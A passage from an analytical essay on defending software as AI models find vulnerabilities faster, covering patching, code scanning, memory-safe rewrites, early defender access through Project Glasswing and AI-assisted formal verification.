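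The newest risk is to programs with a few hundred or a few thousand users and nobody responsible for security, such as browser extensions, plugins and the software in unusual devices. Many will never get a patch. When Carlini and colleagues reported the extension flaws, one developer replied and fixed the problem, and the others didn't answer. Another extension took instructions from a web address whose registration had expired, so anyone could have bought the address. The practical defence for users of abandoned software is to identify and remove it.

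### Defences worth having at any search price

AI models can already build exploits from patches within hours, so installing updates faster would help even if finding vulnerabilities got no cheaper. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) recommends automatic patching for internet-facing systems, an up-to-date inventory, and advance permission to cut off an affected system while staff test a fix. He is an executive at Google, which sells products for this, but most of his advice would have been sound ten years ago.

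Automatic updates can break something, and attackers who take over a supplier can use them to send malicious code. Hospitals and factories often can't restart equipment when they want to, so they need to limit what each machine can reach on the network. That way, an intruder who gets into one machine can't easily move to the next. This also helps against zero-days, for which no patch exists.

Scanning code before release avoids the slowest step, because nobody has to install a fix for a flaw that never shipped. It is already affordable. Campaigns on hardened software cost $10,000 to $20,000, and scans of small packages cost a few cents. But the best agents in the code-review test found about three quarters of the known flaws, and a later model will find some that today's models miss, so developers would have to scan again when better models appear.

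Xiao and colleagues suggest rewriting critical components in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors automatically. For a rough idea of how much this could help, about 65 of the 95 CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard describe a program reading or writing outside its allotted memory, or using memory after releasing it. The share is probably this high because Anthropic searched a lot of older C code. In Unit 42's broader search, only 8% of the flaws were of the kinds fuzzers usually find, and a new language wouldn't have stopped most of the others. Rust code can also still have memory errors, and one of those on Anthropic's list was in a Rust file.

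A rewrite takes a lot of work and can introduce new logic errors, so it makes most sense for code that reads untrusted data. Other defences make whole classes of exploit harder without a rewrite, and Firefox provides some evidence that they work against AI. Pesoli and colleagues describe how Mozilla's engineers read the logs of failed attacks and saw models repeatedly try an escape route that an earlier design change had closed. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences by the evidence for them and rated established secure-design practices highest. Defences built on language models had been measured the least.

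### Bets on the trend

Early access for defenders is useful only while the restricted models are better than the ones attackers can get. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied the large US firms that received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, mainly by comparing them with Chinese technology firms that couldn't get it. The US firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese ones and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

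The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change. If a firm discloses two and a half times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share falls by 60%. The result is therefore good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but much weaker evidence that they prevented attacks. Some of the difference may also have other causes, because Anthropic chose the firms and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules.

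Outside researchers responded to the launch by shifting their attention to other companies' software, so those companies benefited too. Researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

The value of a head start depends on how quickly fixes are released and installed. Suppose defenders get a new model six months before attackers have anything as good, and they take a month to find a flaw and three months to release a fix. That leaves two months to install it. At Lohn and Jackson's rate, 34% of machines would have the patch in time, compared with 89% at the rate in Abbasi's data. If releasing the fix took one month instead of three, the figures would be 57% and 99%. Helping maintainers release fixes faster could therefore be worth as much as giving them the model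 earlier.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing at its launch, but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. If fixing vulnerabilities is now the bottleneck, more of the money should go to people who write and review fixes.

Defenders could also try machine-checked proofs, a more ambitious approach. Such a proof shows that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, and a separate program checks each step. People have rarely attempted this for ordinary software because it takes so long. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude, in work with the company Theorem, had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude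 first had to patch bugs it found.

A proof covers only the properties and conditions it specifies. For example, one library's proof shows that single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Triggering the old FFmpeg flaw required a video frame with 65,536 slices, so a proof limited to much smaller frames would have missed it. Proofs of memory safety also don't show whether a login system admits the wrong person.

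Proving large amounts of software correct will be practical only if AI keeps getting cheaper and better at it. But a finished proof stays useful even if attackers' models improve, because no search can find a flaw that the proof rules out. Developers have to redo the affected parts of the proof when they change the code, so the best place to start is with small, rarely changed libraries that many programs use.
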